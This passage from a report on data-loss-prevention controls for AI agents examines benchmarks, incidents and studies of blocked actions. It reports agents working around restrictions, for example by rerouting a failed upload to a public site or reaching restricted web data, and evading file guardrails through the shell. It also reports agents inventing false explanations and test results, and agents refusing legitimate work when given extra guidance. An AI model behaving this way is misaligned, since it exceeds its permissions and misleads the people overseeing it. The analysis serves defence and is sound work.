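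The trade-off looks worse for newer models. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded. DRIFT cut its completion rate to 28.3% and could have lowered the attack success rate by at most 0.9 percentage points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, and stronger attacks would make the defences more valuable. They also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, because a pause for the user counted as a failure. The agents might have completed some of the lost tasks if they had been able to ask.

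At the low end of the cost range, *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) gave Claude Code written guidance drawn from earlier failures. The average run cost 2.5% more, up from $0.158 to $0.162, and took 3.9% longer. But AgentGuard doesn't intercept any actions, so these figures measure the overhead of extra instructions, not of blocked actions.

Each of the 100 test tasks contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. With the instructions, the agent skipped or refused legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it never did without them. It also avoided more traps, and the share of runs that were correct throughout rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. Because the total bill rose by only 2.5%, the cost per correct run fell from about $0.73 to $0.46.

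### What a test of DLP rules would record

None of these benchmarks contains a DLP rule. Boundary-Bench restricts destinations, folders and privileges regardless of content, so it would treat a sheet of order numbers and a sheet of real card numbers identically. Davidovich and colleagues measured what the restrictions cost but not how well they protected anything, so there is no count of prevented leaks to compare with the cost.

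Their headline losses also predict the effect of DLP poorly, because much of the loss came from restrictions that DLP doesn't impose. Removing administrator rights alone accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 percentage points lost on the 82 solvable tasks. The network, file and further privilege limits added only 1.8 points, though they might have caused a larger loss on their own, because some of the tasks they would have blocked may have already failed.

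*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a gateway that is closer to DLP because it compares an action's destination with the user's request and a directory of known contacts. The researchers replayed the correct steps for AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and the gateway blocked a needed step in six. Five of those tasks required inviting someone whose email address appeared only on a web page. An employee who emails a new customer at an address found online would trigger the same false alarm. Because the replay had no live agent, it can't show what an agent would have done after the denial.

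A DLP test could start with matched jobs, such as sending the haulier a sheet of order numbers and then a sheet of real card numbers in the same layout. Each job would run with no check, with a bare denial, with an explained denial and with a person available to answer. Researchers should use sheets known to trigger the rule, because at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 1,000 ordinary uploads would yield only about four false denials.

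Benchmark results should show separately whether the forbidden transfer stopped and whether the required one still happened. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) shows how a single success score can mislead. In one example, an agent had to create a lunch appointment, and a planted action also forwarded a private invitation to a stranger. The agent created the appointment with and without the block, but the block raised the score from zero to one because the benchmark penalized the extra email.

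Logs should also distinguish what the agent proposed, what the software decided and what reached the outside world. Retinraj (*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, 2026) kept these three records for simulated invoices, tickets and payments that had timed out on the first attempt. After a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the action took effect, so a retry might complete the job or duplicate it. An upload held for inspection could leave an agent with the same uncertainty.

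Retinraj also found that the wording of the task could determine whether agents recovered correctly. When the first attempt had not gone through, they did so in 39 of 576 runs. They did so in all 576 after the instructions explained that "exactly one" meant one final result, not one attempt, and how to check before retrying. A DLP test that used only one wording could therefore make agents seem unable to recover when the instruction was just unclear.

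For each denial, researchers would then classify the agent's response and add up the tokens, the time spent waiting for a person and the value of any work left undone. When the sheets are harmless, this total is Cf, the cost of a false block in the earlier cost rule. When they contain real card numbers, researchers would need to follow the data through renamed columns, compressed files and other destinations. The share that still gets out is r in the same rule, and none of these benchmarks measures r for DLP.

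## Incident reports: ignored alerts, disabled guardrails and agents that took another route

Unlike the benchmarks, incident reports can show that an ignored alert or a failed upload led to trouble in real work. They rarely show how often this happens, because people usually write them only after something has gone wrong.

### Ignored alerts at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target, along with personal information about up to 70 million customers. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press reports and expert analyses.

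The attackers got into Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor that had remote access. By 30 November they had infected most of the company's tills, and that day they installed another program on a Target server to move the card data out. FireEye security software reportedly raised an urgent alert at each installation, including the updates on 2 and 3 December. Target's antivirus software had already flagged the same server around 28 November.

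The security team did not act on the FireEye alerts. The software could have deleted the program automatically, but the team had not allowed it to. Data began leaving on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert, and kept leaving for two weeks. Target's managers testified that they learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

The evidence that alert fatigue caused this is thin, although it looks like a textbook case. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought that analysts could have mistaken it for a false positive if the system was raising frequent alarms. Their analysis doesn't establish how many alerts the team received or how many were false. The analysts may instead have recognised a real threat but underestimated it, or assumed that someone else was dealing with it.

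It is also unclear why automatic deletion was left off. Caution would have been understandable, since 30 November fell two days after Thanksgiving and a false detection could have deleted a program that the shops needed. But leaving removal to people is safe only if someone responds to the alerts. Otherwise, the software has the same weakness as a DLP rule in monitor mode whose log nobody reads.

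These were malware alerts, not DLP alerts. Target's chief financial officer testified that the company also had DLP tools, but the committee's analysis doesn't explain what those tools did while the thieves sent the card data out in plain text. The breach is therefore evidence of the harm that unread alerts can lead to, but not of how accurate DLP was.

### Public reports of damage by coding agents

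*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub pages where users report software problems, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The reports describe confirmed harm in 158 cases, demonstrate a possible attack in 49, and describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect in 83.

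The researchers assigned causes to each report, often more than one:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| A guardrail failed, was easy to get round or didn't fit the work | 147 |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The model ignored or lost an instruction | 56 |
| The approval prompt was uninformative | 31 |
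| An attacker had planted instructions | 21 |

Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, so six involved both. An uninformative prompt is, for example, a request to run a setup script that doesn't show the script's contents. Even a user who reads such a prompt carefully can't make an informed decision, so reducing fatigue would not have prevented all 105 incidents.

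In one report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Blocking the deletion of the duplicates was a false alarm, because the user wanted them gone. But turning off the protection exposed every other file too, much as exempting the haulier's whole domain would expose real card lists. Sandboxes caused similar trouble by blocking test suites and project builds. The software then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and the researchers found that repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off.

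The collection can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and GitHub's Copilot in 28, but Claude Code may have had more users doing riskier work, or users more inclined to complain in public. Automatic approval was involved in 28% of the reports, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but the closeness of these figures doesn't show that bypass mode adds little danger. The reports cover 13 products over two years, and people who knowingly turned off the prompts may be too embarrassed to report the result.

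Leaks are probably underrepresented because copying a password leaves everything in place, so a developer is less likely to notice it than a missing folder. Leaks make up 17% of the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, or about 35 cases, while the others mostly involve overwritten or deleted files. In 8% of the reports where the user's awareness was known, the user never noticed the incident. These cases typically involved credential theft that security researchers later uncovered.

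Leaks make up 17% of the reported cases, but their true share could be much higher if people report them less often than other incidents. Suppose people publicly report one in 100 leaks and one in ten other cases, such as damaged files. The 35 reported leaks would then represent 3,500 and the other 172 cases would represent 1,720, so leaks would make up two-thirds of the real total. These reporting rates are invented, but nothing in the reports rules them out.

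The researchers built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, so the user or the agent can undo a bad deletion. In tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks. Staging can't reverse a leak, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

### From a failed upload to a public website

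In August 2026, Anthropic described an incident from its internal use of Claude Code. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer denied that attempt, and the software asked the user what to do next.

Anthropic writes only that the first upload failed, so the cause may have been a technical fault rather than a denial. Strictly, this was overreach, not rerouting. The distinction may matter little for DLP, because some checks return an ordinary error with no explanation, as the operating system did in Boundary-Bench. An agent that gets such an error can't tell a forbidden upload from a broken connection and may look for another route in either case.

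Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude was trying to leak the report. The upload was presumably intended to make the report available to colleagues, but the fallback would have made it available to everyone. A person would probably have inferred from the choice of an internal drive that the report should stay inside the company.

Anthropic chose this incident as one of three to illustrate the reviewer's successes. In the other two, the reviewer stopped Claude from shutting down other people's computing jobs and from giving an account far more power than the user had requested. The article doesn't include internal cases that the reviewer missed, so these examples can't show how often a fallback like this one gets past it.

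Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives fuller evidence that agents go round restrictions. It covers four kinds of behaviour, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that its owner had restricted to people with an access token or a paid account, and got round limits on its own web-fetching tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

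"Most cases" here means most of the unintended actions that Anthropic had identified. The report excludes cases where Claude met a restriction and stopped, because nothing unintended happened. Claude might therefore stop at 99% of restrictions and still have worked around one in most of the published cases. To estimate how often it works around restrictions, Anthropic would have to count every restriction that Claude met.

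The published categories also mostly concern data coming in, such as pages Claude was not supposed to read, whereas DLP restricts data going out. An agent that finds a second way to read a page might not look as hard for a second way to send a file. But the restrictions were apparently genuine rather than false alarms, so a new route around them was a failure of control.

According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes some of the routes and is practical for a test, which can use copies of websites, but the wholesaler's agent needs a live connection to send the haulier its orders.

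A restriction can also fail because it covers only one tool. In 77 of the 290 file reports, the agent's built-in file tools enforced a rule that did not apply to shell commands, so an agent blocked from reading or deleting a file with those tools could do so through the shell. An organisation that applies DLP to email but not to web uploads would have the same kind of gap.

### How a false block can cause a leak

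These incidents suggest that a false alarm can cause a real leak when an agent works around the block, a harm that a count of false alarms doesn't measure. Suppose the card rule mistakes the forty numbers in the wholesaler's sheet for card numbers and blocks a legitimate upload, so the agent posts the sheet on a public site and sends the haulier a link. The sheet was harmless as long as only the haulier could open it, but now anyone who finds the page can read the company's orders.

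The DLP log would show a blocked upload and perhaps nothing afterwards, so this would look like a success. If the rule had let the file through, the company would at least have had a record of what was sent and to whom. A false block on a monitored channel can therefore leave the security team with less information as well as less control.

The earlier cost rule can include this risk. Let q be the chance that a false block leads to a leak by another route, and Ce the cost of that leak. The average cost of a false block then rises from Cf to Cf + q × Ce. In the earlier example with a ten-cent retry, blocking was worthwhile if a leak would cost more than about $4. If one false block in 1,000 led to a public posting that cost $5,000, the average false block would cost $5.10, and the threshold would rise to about $216. These figures are invented, and q can't be estimated from the incidents. But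 even a small q could add more than the cost of the retry, so an organisation can't assume that false blocks are cheap because agents recover from them quickly.

An organisation can lower q by offering the agent a safe alternative when it denies an action. The denial message could list the order form on the haulier's website as an approved alternative, or include an instruction to leave the file where it is and ask. The security team could also look closely at whatever an agent sends in the minutes after a denial. Leaks may be more common there than among uploads in general, which would make alerts on those transfers more precise.

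### Employees who turn to personal accounts

Employees can do something similar. Someone whose work email blocks a file can send it from a personal account or photograph the screen with a phone, and the company's software may have no record of either. They may be trying to finish the job rather than steal anything, and if the rule has wrongly blocked files before, they have some reason to think it is wrong again.

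But an employee who uses a personal account usually knows that it is outside the company's control, while an agent may choose a public site without recognising that the data was supposed to stay private. The employee also has to make some effort and may worry about being caught, which gives them time to ask a colleague instead, whereas an agent can try the next route within seconds. Even if agents posted data publicly after only one denial in 1,000, this could happen regularly in a company whose agents make millions of calls.

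Other differences make agents easier to control. A company can't inspect an employee's phone, but it can decide which accounts, tools and websites an agent may use. The agent's software can also record a block and the agent's next attempt in the same log, so an investigator could search for every upload that followed one. These advantages shrink when the agent runs on a developer's own computer with all the developer's access, including to any logged-in personal accounts.

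Confining the agent may also lead its user to work around a false block. An employee who returns from a meeting to find the order sheet unsent and the lorry waiting might email it from a personal account. The false block would then have pushed the data off the monitored channel, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

### Agents that invent explanations

A false block is easier to fix if the user learns about it. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a paper from JPMorgan, examines agents that gave a false reason for not doing what the user asked.

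The study began with a chance observation. During a trial, a banking agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused several attempts to trick it into releasing payment information. When the user threatened to end the connection, the agent responded three times in a row with a fake software crash. It carried on normally once the user offered a verification code.

To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers gave GPT-4o rules it could not all follow. For example, it had to help a customer with a bill but was not allowed to open the billing records. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Over nine levels, the researchers added pressure and removed honest ways out, such as stepping out of the bank employee role or citing company policy.

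At the four lowest levels, the agent invented nothing in 360 replies. It suggested another department, dropped its role 26 times, and disclosed information from its instructions or the conversation 62 times. The paper counts those disclosures as honest exits, but a DLP administrator could count them as leaks. The agent sometimes stayed truthful under pressure by failing to keep data confidential.

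At higher levels, the agent made things up. It told one customer about a slow hand-off to a "billing module" that appeared nowhere in its instructions. The researchers ran eight longer sessions of 60 replies each, and the agent invented answers in six of them. In those six, the first invented answer came between the 11th and 32nd reply, and each session had between one and 30.

The setup made fabrication more likely than it would be in most offices. The added instructions allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of strategy. At the highest levels, they also included fragments of error messages for it to complete. Few customers would press on for dozens of replies. Rodríguez and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and acknowledge that newer models may behave differently. The fake crash from the original trial did not recur.

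Agents also give false accounts outside this experiment. In 11% of the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent misreported what had happened, for example by inventing test results. Those accounts followed damage rather than a block, so they don't show that DLP denials lead agents to misreport.

If the wholesaler's agent falsely told the employee that the haulier's website was down, the employee would ring the haulier instead of the DLP administrator. Nobody would report the false alarm, so the rule could block the next day's orders too.

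The sensible precaution is to tell the agent at the start that a company rule stopped the upload, and to let it give the user that reason. In the experiment, correcting the agent later often failed. The researchers supplied the correct billing data partway through six single trials, and the agent ignored it in four. In all four, it had already invented at least two answers. Explanations carry some risk, because someone who asks enough questions could work out the rules from the refusals. Saying that a rule applied, without giving its exact threshold, would reveal less.

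### One developer's text-matching guard

False alarms that agents cause in ordinary work rarely become public. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a log of 118 agent failures, nearly all from six weeks of work on a personal collection of notes and scripts. Three agent tools edited the collection, and a guard program checked each proposed shell command against a list of forbidden patterns.

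The guard once blocked a harmless document edit because the edit command quoted a forbidden command as text. The card detector makes a similar mistake with order numbers. The guard's false alarm recurred weeks later, which shows how a known problem can go unfixed when the one person who maintains the rule has other work.

In records of 74 Claude Code sessions, the guard stopped 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi presents these figures as evidence that the guard was useful despite its faults. However, 13 of 19 is not a detection rate, because the log doesn't classify the deletions as harmful or harmless. Some of the 13 may have been routine clean-ups, and some of the six that ran may have been what the developer wanted. The guard did miss one dangerous command when extra options came before the part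 it was checking for.

The developer later recreated a situation in which an agent had wiped out unsaved notes, and ran it six times with a newer model, three times with the guard and three without. The model saved the notes each time and never attempted the destructive command, so the guard's rule against it may no longer be needed. Six runs are too few to justify retiring the rule, since a model that made the mistake in 39% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all six. But if newer models stop making a mistake, a rule against it will still produce false alarms while preventing little. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model each rule was written for and retesting the rule after an upgrade.

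The log also contains a small data leak of the kind DLP is supposed to catch. An agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then included the identifier when it described the removal in the project's change log. The program that scanned for secrets did not check the change log. The agent was documenting its work as the developer's rules required, not working around a block.
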